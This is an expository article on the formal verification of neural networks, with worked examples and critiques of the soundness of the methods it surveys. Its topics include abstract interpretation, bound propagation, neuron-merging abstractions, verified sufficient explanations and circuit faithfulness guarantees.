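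The recipe for the best abstract operation is no longer available, so designers have to invent a rule for each kind of layer and prove it sound, and they may reasonably choose different rules. Ordinary programs are even harder to analyze, because the analysis must merge several descriptions into one at the end of a branch or loop, and there may be no best way to merge them. Feed-forward networks have no loops, so most network verifiers avoid that difficulty.

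A larger shape can be more useful than a smaller one if it keeps the link between input and output. Goubault and Putot consider a program that computes x + 1 if x is at least zero and x − 1 otherwise, then subtracts x. The answer is always 1 or −1. One zonotope describes the value before the subtraction as x + η, where η is a new symbol between −1 and 1. Subtracting x leaves η, so the final bound is [−1, 1]. Another zonotope fits more tightly around the possible pairs of x and this value, but it uses new symbols that have no link to the original x, so subtracting x gives [−3, 3]. The link matters for explanations because they are supposed to relate a network's output to its input.

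### From program analysis to neural networks

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied this theory to image classifiers. One example was a handwritten 8 and all the pictures that can be made from it by brightening its 84 brightest pixels. At ordinary computer precision there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ of these pictures, too many to test, but a single zonotope describes them exactly. AI2 passed the zonotope through an abstract version of each layer and proved that the network classified every picture as an 8.

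The evaluation of AI2 covered 20 networks, the largest with about 53,000 neurons. Earlier verifiers turned the network into a logical formula and gave it to a constraint solver, which often took hours even for simple networks. Most of those tools couldn't handle convolutional layers, which slide the same small filter across an image.

A year later, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. General polyhedra are more precise than zonotopes, but their number of constraints can grow exponentially, which makes them impractical for networks with thousands of neurons. DeepPoly keeps only one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and an interval for each neuron.

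For a ReLU whose input z can have either sign, the upper bound is the straight line joining the ends of the graph. Both 0 and z are natural lower bounds, and keeping both would be more precise, but the constraints would then multiply from layer to layer. DeepPoly therefore keeps whichever lower bound encloses the smaller area with the upper bound.

One example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a third adds the results. Interval analysis gives each of the first two neurons a maximum of 2, so their sum is at most 4. DeepPoly's upper bounds for these neurons are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When they are added, x₂ cancels and leaves x₁ + 2, so the third neuron outputs at most 3. The true maximum is 2, so the interval bound is too high by 2 and DeepPoly's bound is too high by 1.

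CROWN, a closely related method, belongs to a family called linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. These methods bound each output by linear functions of the original inputs, and the bounds hold for every input in the region. A verifier can then find the worst case by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the bound worst.

The coefficients of such a bound can also help construct explanations, and Boumazouza and colleagues use them to find inputs that can't change a classification. For each rival class, CROWN gives an upper bound on the rival's score minus the winner's, and the rival can't win while this bound is below zero. Suppose the bound is −1 at the original image, and that letting three pixels vary could raise it by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Any one pixel can vary safely, and so can the last two together. But the first two together could raise the bound by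 1.1, so the method can't mark both as irrelevant.

Changing either of two pixels alone can leave the answer unchanged even when changing both would alter it, so checking pixels one at a time would miss their combined effect. Adding up their worst-case contributions accounts for it. But if the bound is already positive at the original image, it is vacuous, and the method can't declare any pixel irrelevant.

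### A failed proof decides nothing

As the first section explained, a proof about an over-approximation also holds for the network, but a failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, the two-neuron network never outputs more than 1.5 on [−1, 1], but interval analysis can't prove this because its bound is [0, 2]. It also can't prove that the output never exceeds 0.9, and that claim is false, because the network returns 1 when x = 1. We can't tell from the interval bound alone which of the two claims is true.

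Disproving a claim requires a real input that violates it, so PyRAT tries random inputs and deliberate attacks on the original network before it starts the abstract analysis. It can return "true" with a proof, "false" with a counterexample, or "unknown", or it can run out of time. An apparent counterexample that exists only in the abstraction is a false alarm, though some methods use it to decide where the abstraction needs more detail.

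Testing has the opposite asymmetry. A finite set of test runs is an under-approximation, which contains only real behaviours but not all of them. Any failure it finds is therefore a real failure of the network, but passing every test does not guarantee correct behaviour on untested inputs. Cousot and Cousot make a similar point about commercial program analysers that consider only the first two passes through a loop. Such tools may find real errors, but their results are not guaranteed to cover every run of the program.

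A simplified explanation may be neither kind of approximation, so a proof about it alone may not hold for the network. Boumazouza and colleagues raise this objection to methods that compute a provably correct explanation for a simpler surrogate model. Urban and Miné describe an older form of the problem in model checking, where engineers prove properties of a simplified, hand-built model and the result holds only for that model.

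A simplification S and a proved tolerance δ together form an over-approximation of the network N. If |N(x) − S(x)| ≤ δ for every x in a region, the network's output always lies between S(x) − δ and S(x) + δ in that region, so anything proved about the whole band also holds for the network. For example, if S never exceeds 3 and δ is 0.2, the network never exceeds 3.2. But if S reaches 3.1 at some input, the network's output there could be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.3, so it may or may not exceed 3.

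### Splitting the problem until every case is settled

A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true. It is complete if it also proves every true property and refutes every false one. For programs in general, no automatic tool can be both, because the underlying problem is undecidable. A ReLU network is simpler. Each neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero, so there are only finitely many combinations of states. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function.

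Branch-and-bound turns an incomplete analysis into a complete one by splitting the region or the states of the neurons. In the two-neuron network, it can split at zero:

- On [−1, 0], the first neuron is off and the second returns −x, so the output is in [0, 1].
- On [0, 1], the first neuron returns x and the second is off, so the output is again in [0, 1].

Intervals alone now give the exact range. A verifier discards each part it can prove and splits the others again. Splitting on a neuron's state removes the error from approximating that neuron, but n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so completeness is often infeasible in practice.

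Urban and Miné report that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, took several hours to check networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and more than two days in one case. Its successor, Marabou, took no more than an hour to check each property in the same benchmarks.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds. It won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues, whose own tool came second in 2024. The α in its name (unrelated to the abstraction function) stands for adjustable slopes. For any slope s between 0 and 1, the line sz lies on or below ReLU(z), so the verifier can try many slopes and keep those that give the tightest result. The β stands for multipliers used to include a split's conditions, such as x ≥ 0, in the bound.

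This search can't make the result unsound, because every permitted slope and multiplier gives a valid bound. On the two-neuron network, a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives the lower bound x, which falls to −1. A slope of 0 for both gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact. The first bound is looser but still valid, so the verifier can stop searching at any time and use the bound it has.

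Soundness for real numbers doesn't automatically cover the rounding that computers do. On ordinary processors, PyRAT can account for it by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT can't control the direction of rounding on the graphics chips that make large analyses fast, so its guarantee there doesn't cover rounding errors.

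### Probabilistic versions give estimates

A worst-case bound doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. Probabilistic abstract interpretation instead follows a probability distribution over the inputs through the network. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) divides the space of inputs into cells and represents all the probability in a cell by a single point. It replaces the Galois connection with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a kind of best available inverse for maps that lose information. The pseudo-inverse spreads a cell's probability evenly over the values in the cell, whatever the original distribution was.

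In their experiment with handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels. The researchers divide each image into 16 squares and make each square entirely dark or entirely bright, which leaves 65,536 patterns. Running the network on these patterns shows, for example, that a bright top-left corner tends to suggest a 3, but it doesn't show how the network classifies the far larger number of images with other shades and shapes.

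*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) groups the inputs into clusters and runs each layer only on the centre of each cluster. One of its examples uses a zonotope of inputs and a layer whose first output is 2x₁ − x₂. The two cluster centres give about −0.39 and 0.39 for this output, but a direct calculation with the zonotope shows that its true values range from −2 to 2.

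Both methods therefore produce estimates, not sound bounds. According to the paper on grids, the probabilistic approach describes an average case and is "not safe" in the sense of the classical theory. The grid experiment also has no stated confidence level or error bound, so it doesn't provide a statistical certificate. The estimates can help people see where most inputs go, but they can't support a claim about every input in a region.

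## Can a smaller network provably stand in for a larger one?

Abstract interpretation leaves a network unchanged and simplifies its inputs by replacing many points with one description. The network can also be simplified. An exact verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a proof that would take too long for a large network may be quick for a small one. The difficulty is ensuring that the proof also holds for the large network.

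Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, found a way to do this for ReLU networks. They take a network N with a single output and a claim of the form "the output never exceeds c". (Adding a few neurons at the end turns many claims about several outputs into this form.) They then build a smaller network N̄ such that

N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x.

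The smaller network N̄ always outputs at least as much as the original network N, so if N̄ never exceeds c, neither does N. N̄'s output may be far above N's, which makes proofs harder to find but never makes them wrong.

### Merging neurons

The basic step merges two neurons in the same layer into one. This changes the values that reach the next layer, which is safe only if it can't lower the output. Each neuron must therefore affect the output in a known direction. A neuron is "inc" if raising its value raises the output, and "dec" if lowering its value raises the output. A neuron is also "pos" if all its outgoing weights are positive, and "neg" if they are all negative.

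Most neurons in a trained network fit none of these classes. For example, a neuron may feed one neuron in the next layer with weight 2 and another with weight −1. The solution is to replace it with two copies. Both keep all the incoming weights, so they compute the same value, but one keeps only the outgoing weight 2 and the other only the −1. Together they contribute exactly what the original did to the next layer.

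After this step every neuron is pos or neg. The procedure then works backwards from the output, which is inc by definition, and duplicates any neuron that feeds both inc and dec neurons. A pos neuron that feeds only inc neurons is itself inc, because raising it raises all of them. A pos neuron that feeds only dec neurons is dec, and for neg neurons the labels are reversed. Each of the two steps at most doubles the number of hidden neurons, so the new network has at most four times as many as the original. It computes exactly the same function.

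Two neurons can now merge if they are in the same layer and have the same labels:

- Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

For example, the network N(a, b) = ReLU(2a + b) + 3·ReLU(a − b), where a and b are never negative, has two neurons that are both pos and inc. Merging them keeps the larger weight on each input (2 for a and 1 for b) and adds the outgoing weights (1 + 3 = 4), which gives N̄(a, b) = 4·ReLU(2a + b). At a = b = 1, N returns 3 and N̄ returns 12, so the upper bound holds but is very loose there.

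The bound holds everywhere for the same reason. When the incoming values are not negative, larger weights give a larger sum, so the merged neuron's activation is at least as high as each original's. Because its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, merging has the same effect as raising both original neurons to the merged value. Both are inc, so raising them can't lower the output. For dec neurons, the smaller weights lower both values, which also can't lower the output. Further merges can't lower it either.

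The bound can fail when an incoming value is negative. At a = 0 and b = −1, N returns 3 but N̄ returns 0. Elboher and colleagues state their result for every input, and point out in an example that the values reaching the merged neurons come from earlier ReLUs and so can't be negative. That is true of every hidden layer except the first, which receives the raw inputs. If those have a known minimum, one can make them non-negative by adding a constant to each and adjusting the biases to compensate.

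Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, however large the original was. Liu, Xing and colleagues later showed in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) that the inc and dec labels are enough on their own. With only those labels, the copying step at most doubles the network, and full merging leaves at most two neurons per layer.

N̄ gives only an upper bound on N's output. A lower bound comes from applying the same rules to −N, which in the example gives 4·ReLU(a − b). At a = b = 1, the two merged networks together guarantee only that N's output is between 0 and 12.

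### Refinement after a failed proof

Suppose we want to prove that N never exceeds 6 when a and b are between 0 and 1. The claim is true, because N's maximum is 5, at a = 1 and b = 0. But N̄ reaches 12 at a = b = 1, so a verifier reports that input as a counterexample. Running N on the same input gives 3, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning it violates the claim only in the merged network.

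Counterexample-guided refinement uses such failures to improve the abstraction:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network, and ask a verifier to prove the claim for it.
2. If the proof succeeds, the claim also holds for the original network.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the original also violates the claim, the claim is false.
4. Otherwise, split a merged neuron and return to the verifier.

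Each split produces a network whose output lies between those of the previous network and the original. The loop is guaranteed to end if every call to the verifier ends, because enough splits restore the original network.

Elboher and colleagues choose which neuron to split off by comparing each original neuron with the merged one that replaced it. They multiply the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in activation on the spurious counterexample, and split off the neuron with the largest product. In one of their examples, three neurons have activations of 1, 4 and 2 on the counterexample, while the merged neuron has 4. The products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron is split off and the other two stay merged.

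The method was tested on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each of which has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden. The verifier Marabou had up to 20 hours for each of 90 questions about when the networks advise that the path is clear. It settled 35 alone and 58 with merging. On the questions that both versions settled, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes.

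The networks used to settle these questions were no smaller than the originals. They averaged 385 neurons, because the copying step had expanded each network to about 1,200 hidden neurons. The researchers presume that these networks were easier to verify because many neurons remained merged. On 900 questions about small changes to the input, the final networks were smaller than the originals, averaging 104 neurons, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.03. But merging settled only 805 of these questions, while Marabou alone settled 893.

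Two later papers sped up refinement. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse results from earlier proofs. Suppose a verifier has shown that the merged network never violates the claim while a certain merged inc neuron is on. After that neuron splits in two, the refined network can't violate the claim while both parts are on, because the merged neuron would have been on too and the merged network's output is at least as high as the refined one's. The verifier can therefore skip those cases. Liu and colleagues report that their version is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the original method.

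These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were tiny and later competition winners such as α,β-CROWN don't depend on merging neurons. But the method showed that a proof about a reduced network can also be a proof about the original.

### Networks that return sets

Part of Liu and colleagues' speed-up comes from an alternative to merging that they call freezing. It replaces an inc neuron with its highest possible value in the region, or a dec neuron with its lowest, and moves that constant into the next layer's biases. When a and b are between 0 and 1, ReLU(a − b) never exceeds 1, so freezing that neuron at 1 turns N into ReLU(2a + b) + 3. This never exceeds 6, which proves the claim that merging couldn't prove.

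Freezing keeps only one end of the neuron's range. If we keep both, the result is a network that returns a set. ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1 and has an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes something between 0 and 3:

N(a, b) ∈ ReLU(2a + b) + [0, 3].

The network S(a, b) = ReLU(2a + b) + 1.5 has one neuron instead of two and stays within δ = 1.5 of N throughout the region, so it is a sound simplified explanation in the sense of the first section.

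| Replacement for N, with a and b in [0, 1] | At a = b = 1 | Upper bound on the region |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 3 | 5 |
| Merged: 4·ReLU(2a + b) | 12 | 12 |
| Frozen: ReLU(2a + b) + 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Set-valued: ReLU(2a + b) + [0, 3] | [3, 6] | 6 |

Ladner and Althoff proposed a general version of the set-valued construction in 2023, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* restates and uses it. The construction first bounds every neuron in a layer over the region of interest, using the bound propagation described in the last section. It then deletes a group of neurons, multiplies their ranges by their outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer's biases, which become sets. The later layers process sets instead of single values. Each neuron's true value stays inside its set, by the same argument as for abstract operations.

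This construction works best on neurons whose outputs barely vary. Many networks use the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between 0 and 1. A sigmoid neuron whose input stays very large always outputs a value close to 1, so replacing it with a narrow interval loses almost no precision. However, the intervals are valid only on the region for which they were computed. Elboher and colleagues' merged network does not have this restriction, as long as the incoming values are non-negative.

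In 2019, Pavithra Prabhakar and Zahra Rahimi Afzal proposed another kind of set-valued network, which uses intervals instead of single weights so that a merged neuron can cover the weights of all the neurons it replaces. According to *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), the method merges randomly chosen neurons and had been tested only on the ACAS Xu networks.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

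Ashok and colleagues instead choose which neurons to merge by their behaviour. They run the network on sample inputs, record each neuron's activations, and use k-means clustering to group neurons in the same layer with similar activations. They then keep one neuron from each group, give it the sum of the group's outgoing weights, and delete the rest.

The method removed 61.7 per cent of the neurons from a network that recognises handwritten digits and has six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, reducing accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. With 50 neurons per layer, it could remove only 5.7 per cent, which suggests that wide networks contain many near-duplicate neurons.

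But the guarantee covers only the samples. Merging two neurons that have equal activations on every sample leaves the output unchanged on those samples but may change it on other inputs. For example, if all the samples lie between 0 and 1, both neurons in the network ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) are zero on every sample, so the method can delete ReLU(x − 1) and double the weight of ReLU(−x). At x = 3, the original network returns 2 and the reduced network returns 0.

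Ashok and colleagues also give a way to transfer proofs, which runs DeepPoly on the reduced network and widens the bounds at each layer by ε, the distance between each deleted neuron and its representative. They describe this as sound, but they define ε using activations on the samples, while the proof has to cover every small change to an input. In the example, ε is zero, so for inputs within 0.2 of the sample x = 0.9, the widened bounds would still put the output at exactly zero, though the true output reaches 0.1 at x = 1.1.

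The method is sound only if ε is a proved bound on the difference between each neuron and its representative over the whole region. Linear bounds or zonotopes could supply this bound, since they can track the inputs both neurons share. Clustering would then be used only to choose which neurons to merge, and a poor choice would loosen the bounds without making them false.

The experiments also show that removing slightly more neurons can stop most or all proofs from transferring. DeepPoly proved a network with six layers of 300 neurons robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. When the researchers removed about 13 to 15 per cent of the neurons, the procedure took 36 minutes and transferred proofs for 190 to 195 images. With 18 per cent removed, it transferred proofs for 63 images, and with 19 per cent removed, it transferred none. DeepPoly could still prove the smallest network robust on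 196 images, but those proofs no longer applied to the original network.

### Explaining a decision with the smaller network

Besides proving properties of the original network, a smaller network can help explain its individual decisions. A sufficient explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of input features whose values determine the prediction. For a network f, an input x and a radius r, a set of features S is sufficient if f predicts the same class for every input that agrees with x on S and differs by at most r on the other features.

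The whole input is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets of features. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. The usual search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each feature, a verifier checks whether freeing it could change the prediction, and the feature stays fixed if it could. An image with 784 pixels needs 784 of these checks, each of which may be slow.

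*Explaining, Fast and Slow* runs these queries on a set-valued network f′. Here S counts as sufficient if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. Proposition 1 of the paper states that if S is sufficient for f′, it is also sufficient for f. The proof uses the fact that every true score lies within its set:

true score of the predicted class ≥ its lower bound ≥ the rival's upper bound ≥ the rival's true score.

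Strictly, this allows a tie between two classes, which a small margin in the middle comparison would rule out.

In the paper's running example, a network with three inputs receives (0, 1, 1). It scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay fixed and feature 1 varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 1 stays within [15, 22] and the score for class 2 within [46, 55]. These ranges don't overlap, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient. Merging all three hidden neurons into one widens the ranges to [12, 28] and [31, 59], but they still don't overlap, so the merged network can also be used to prove that these two features are sufficient.

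Feature 3 alone is also sufficient, but the fully merged network can't be used to prove it because its ranges, [4, 28] and [17, 59], overlap. Merging only the first two neurons gives ranges of [8, 22] and [37, 55], which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds.

For simplicity, this example gives the merged neuron one range and multiplies it by the sum of the outgoing weights. According to the paper, this method is not sound in general. If the outgoing weights are 1 and −1, for instance, their sum is zero, so the merged neuron contributes nothing even when the two original neurons differ. The bounds in this example are valid because all its weights are positive.

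The full algorithm treats each feature in turn. It starts with a network reduced to 10 per cent of its neurons and tries to prove that the feature can be freed. If the proof fails, it looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the counterexample holds there, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise the algorithm restores another 10 per cent of the neurons and tries again, up to the full network. Given the same order of features, it ends with the same minimal explanation as the usual search, and if stopped early it still gives a sufficient explanation.

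The table compares the two searches on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each size is the average number of pixels left in the explanation when a time limit expired.

| Images | Average time, usual search | Average time, with reduction | Size at time limit, usual search | Size at time limit, with reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
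| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Much of the gain comes from varying the size of the network. On MNIST, a network held at 10 per cent of its neurons took about a third as long per query as one held at 90 per cent, but it got stuck at 507 pixels. The 90 per cent network had reached 373 when time ran out. The adaptive search frees the easy pixels with the small network and uses larger ones for the rest.

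Methods without proofs are often faster, but their explanations usually aren't sufficient. Anchors, a popular method that tests candidate explanations on random samples, took about half a second per MNIST digit, but its explanations were sufficient for 25 per cent of inputs on MNIST, 17 per cent on GTSRB and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. In the other cases, changing the pixels it allowed to vary could change the prediction, but the random samples didn't include those changes.

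### Freeing many features at once

FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, also speeds up the search, but it keeps the network intact and uses CROWN's linear bounds to free many features in one step.

As the last section explained, features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. But if freeing one feature alone allows a counterexample, freeing more can't remove it, so a program can test many features in parallel and fix all those that fail.

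To free a whole set A of features at once, FAME uses a batch certificate:

Φ(A) = max over rival classes i of (bᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ over all features j in A).

Here bᵢ is CROWN's upper bound on rival i's lead over the winner at the original input, and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add to that bound. If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake the winner, and the method can free all the features in A together.

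Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem with one limit for each rival, where each feature uses up part of every limit. In one example, the limits for two rivals are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). A simple greedy rule ranks features by the largest share of any limit they use and adds those with the smallest first. It takes the third feature, with a largest share of 0.3, and then the first, with 0.4. Adding the second would bring the total for the first rival to 12, over its limit of 10, so that feature stays fixed. In the experiments, this rule was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver in a single round and found sets nearly as large.

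The bounds are loosest when every pixel may vary, so FAME first computes them for at most m pixels changing at once. It uses these tighter bounds to free up to m pixels. It then recomputes the bounds with those pixels free and at most m others varying, and repeats until it can free no more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, a leading tool that uses Marabou. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find one.

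| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its explanations were smaller on three. FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to CROWN's bounds, so an exact verifier may be able to free more features, which is the purpose of the last column. They can still be smaller than VERIX+'s minimal explanations, because a minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest. For example, features 2 and 3 together may form a minimal explanation of a decision that feature 1 alone would also explain.

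These four networks are very small, with 10 to 20 neurons in each fully connected hidden layer. The researchers also tried a deeper network for CIFAR-10, on which the exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure, including its final checks, freed only 241 on average, and Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain the difference.

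### What the reductions explain

A sufficient explanation identifies features that are enough to guarantee a decision in a given region, but not how the network uses them. It also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, raising the region's radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average size of a sound explanation for a digit from 59 pixels to 219. Testing the pixels in reading order instead of starting with the least sensitive increased it from 153 to 231.

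An explanation's size can also depend on the verifier. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the usual search keeps that pixel in the explanation, even though it may be irrelevant. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) use a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and show a digit where this happens so often that the explanation covers a large part of the image. Their alternative sorts pixels into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a real change of prediction, and those it couldn't decide. For that digit, the second group is small, and its pixels suggest a recognisable change to the digit's shape.

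The reduced networks explain less than their small size suggests. Full merging leaves at most four neurons per layer in any ReLU network, whatever the network's task. It groups neurons by whether they raise or lower the output, so a merged neuron may combine neurons that respond to unrelated things. DeepAbstract groups neurons that respond similarly to the same images, which brings its groups closer to what a person might label, but this similarity is established only for the sampled images unless someone proves it for a whole region of inputs.

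*Explaining, Fast and Slow* suggests that watching an explanation shrink as the network grows may give users more insight. Its experiments measure size, time, sufficiency and overlap with the marked traffic sign, but not whether people understand the network better.

A valid bound can even suggest the wrong mechanism. The merged network 4·ReLU(2a + b) is a correct upper bound on N, but anyone reading it as an explanation would conclude that increasing b increases the output. When a = 1, increasing b from 0 to 1 raises the merged network's output from 8 to 12 but lowers N's output from 5 to 3, because the neuron in N that computes ReLU(a − b) switches off.

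## Can a circuit be proved to match the whole network?

A circuit keeps some of a network's neurons or attention heads, with their original weights, and leaves out the rest. Each part therefore exists in the network, unlike a merged neuron. To test whether those parts account for the network's behaviour, researchers normally run the circuit on sample inputs.

### How researchers find and test circuits

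The search for a circuit starts with a task and a set of inputs that demonstrate it. A standard task for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, is to complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Some researchers trace the responsible heads by hand. Automated methods include ACDC, which prunes connections step by step, and EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

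To test a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it. Besides zeros and averages, they may use activations from a different prompt (resample ablation) or constants trained to keep the output close to the model's (optimal ablation). A common score is

F = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty),

where each term is an average measure of how strongly the output favours the right answer, and "empty" means that everything is patched. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the model on average and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also measures necessity, by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the model fails at the task.

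A high score can depend on parts of the network not counted as part of the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores a circuit of arithmetic neurons this way, but leaves every attention head and all the neurons in the first 16 layers untouched. The score also depends on which values are patched in. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known hand-made circuit of 26 heads for the names task. It scored 0.956 with averages patched in and 0.644 with activations from other prompts.

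Average agreement also hides how a circuit behaves when the model is wrong. With average activations patched in, the four circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on the names task agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The task had only two possible answers, so a circuit that disagreed with a wrong answer gave the right one. The model made 225 errors in one set of 26,000 prompts, so failing to reproduce most of them barely changes a circuit's average agreement.

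The model's errors tend to occur when the margin between answers is small, so slight differences between the circuit and the model can change the result. On some other tasks this explained part of the gap between the circuit's agreement with the model on errors and on correct answers, but on the names task a gap remained when the researchers compared prompts with similar margins. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of errors that the hand-made circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had therefore left out computations that matter mainly when the model fails.

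### Guarantees over a region

Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a region. Write C(z; a) for the circuit's output on input z when the activations outside it have the values a, and N(z) for the network's output. A circuit is input-robust if

for every z in Z, |C(z; a) − N(z)| ≤ δ.

This is the standard claim from the first section, with the patched values a held fixed.

A circuit is patching-robust if it tolerates changes in the patch instead. The input stays fixed at a reference point x, while the patched values can be any that the full network produces on some input z′ in the region:

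for every z′ in Z, |C(x; a(z′)) − N(x)| ≤ δ.

Here a(z′) lists the activations of the omitted parts when the network runs on z′. These activations all come from the same z′, so the patch is always a combination that occurs in an actual run of the network.

A verifier normally takes one network, but these claims compare two, so a siamese encoding combines them into one larger network that produces both outputs. For input-robustness, the encoding places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeds both the same input and builds the fixed patch into the copy. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

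For patching-robustness, the network half receives z′, the circuit half receives x, and extra connections copy the omitted neurons' activations from the network into the circuit. The target N(x) is constant and can be computed beforehand. A three-branch version checks both kinds of robustness together, with z and z′ varying independently.

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons. Suppose the circuit contains only the first, and we patch in zero for the second. The joined network then takes x and outputs both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], a verifier can prove that these two outputs never differ by more than 1. If we ask for δ = 0.5, it can return x = −0.8 as a counterexample, because the network outputs 0.8 and the circuit outputs 0.

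The two halves share an input, so the verifier can cancel what they have in common, as in the earlier zonotope analysis, instead of bounding each output separately.

The check for patching-robustness fixes the input at 0.7 and lets the second neuron take any value it has for inputs in [−1, 1], which is any value from 0 to 1. The circuit then returns 0.7 plus that value, so the error can reach 1. If the patches come only from inputs between 0.6 and 0.8, the second neuron is always off and the circuit is exact.

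Patches from nearby inputs can also let a useless circuit pass a robustness check. At x = −0.5 the network returns 0.5, which comes entirely from the second neuron. Yet the circuit containing only the first neuron is patching-robust over [−0.6, −0.4] with δ = 0.1, because the second neuron's patched value always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, within 0.1 of the correct output. An empty circuit would pass for the same reason. Checking input-robustness exposes the problem, because with zero patched in, the first neuron alone is wrong by up to 0.6 on that region. The check that combines both kinds of robustness also takes its patches from the region, so it can miss the problem. In one run with the combined check, Hadad and colleagues obtained an empty circuit, which they excluded from their results.

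### Four meanings of "minimal"

Every network is a perfectly robust circuit of itself, so a guarantee is informative only if the circuit is much smaller than the network. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network with six components, v₁ to v₆. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the output is the exclusive or, written ⊕, of all six:

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ 0.

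Combining any value with itself in this way gives 0, so the network returns x₂. A circuit is faithful here if its components also combine to x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
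| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₆ changes nothing. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, the last two both equal x₁ and cancel, so removing one breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't. The pair v₂ and v₄ gives x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone, although v₁ does the same job by itself. (The paper's own example of quasi-minimality is the first five components, but that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

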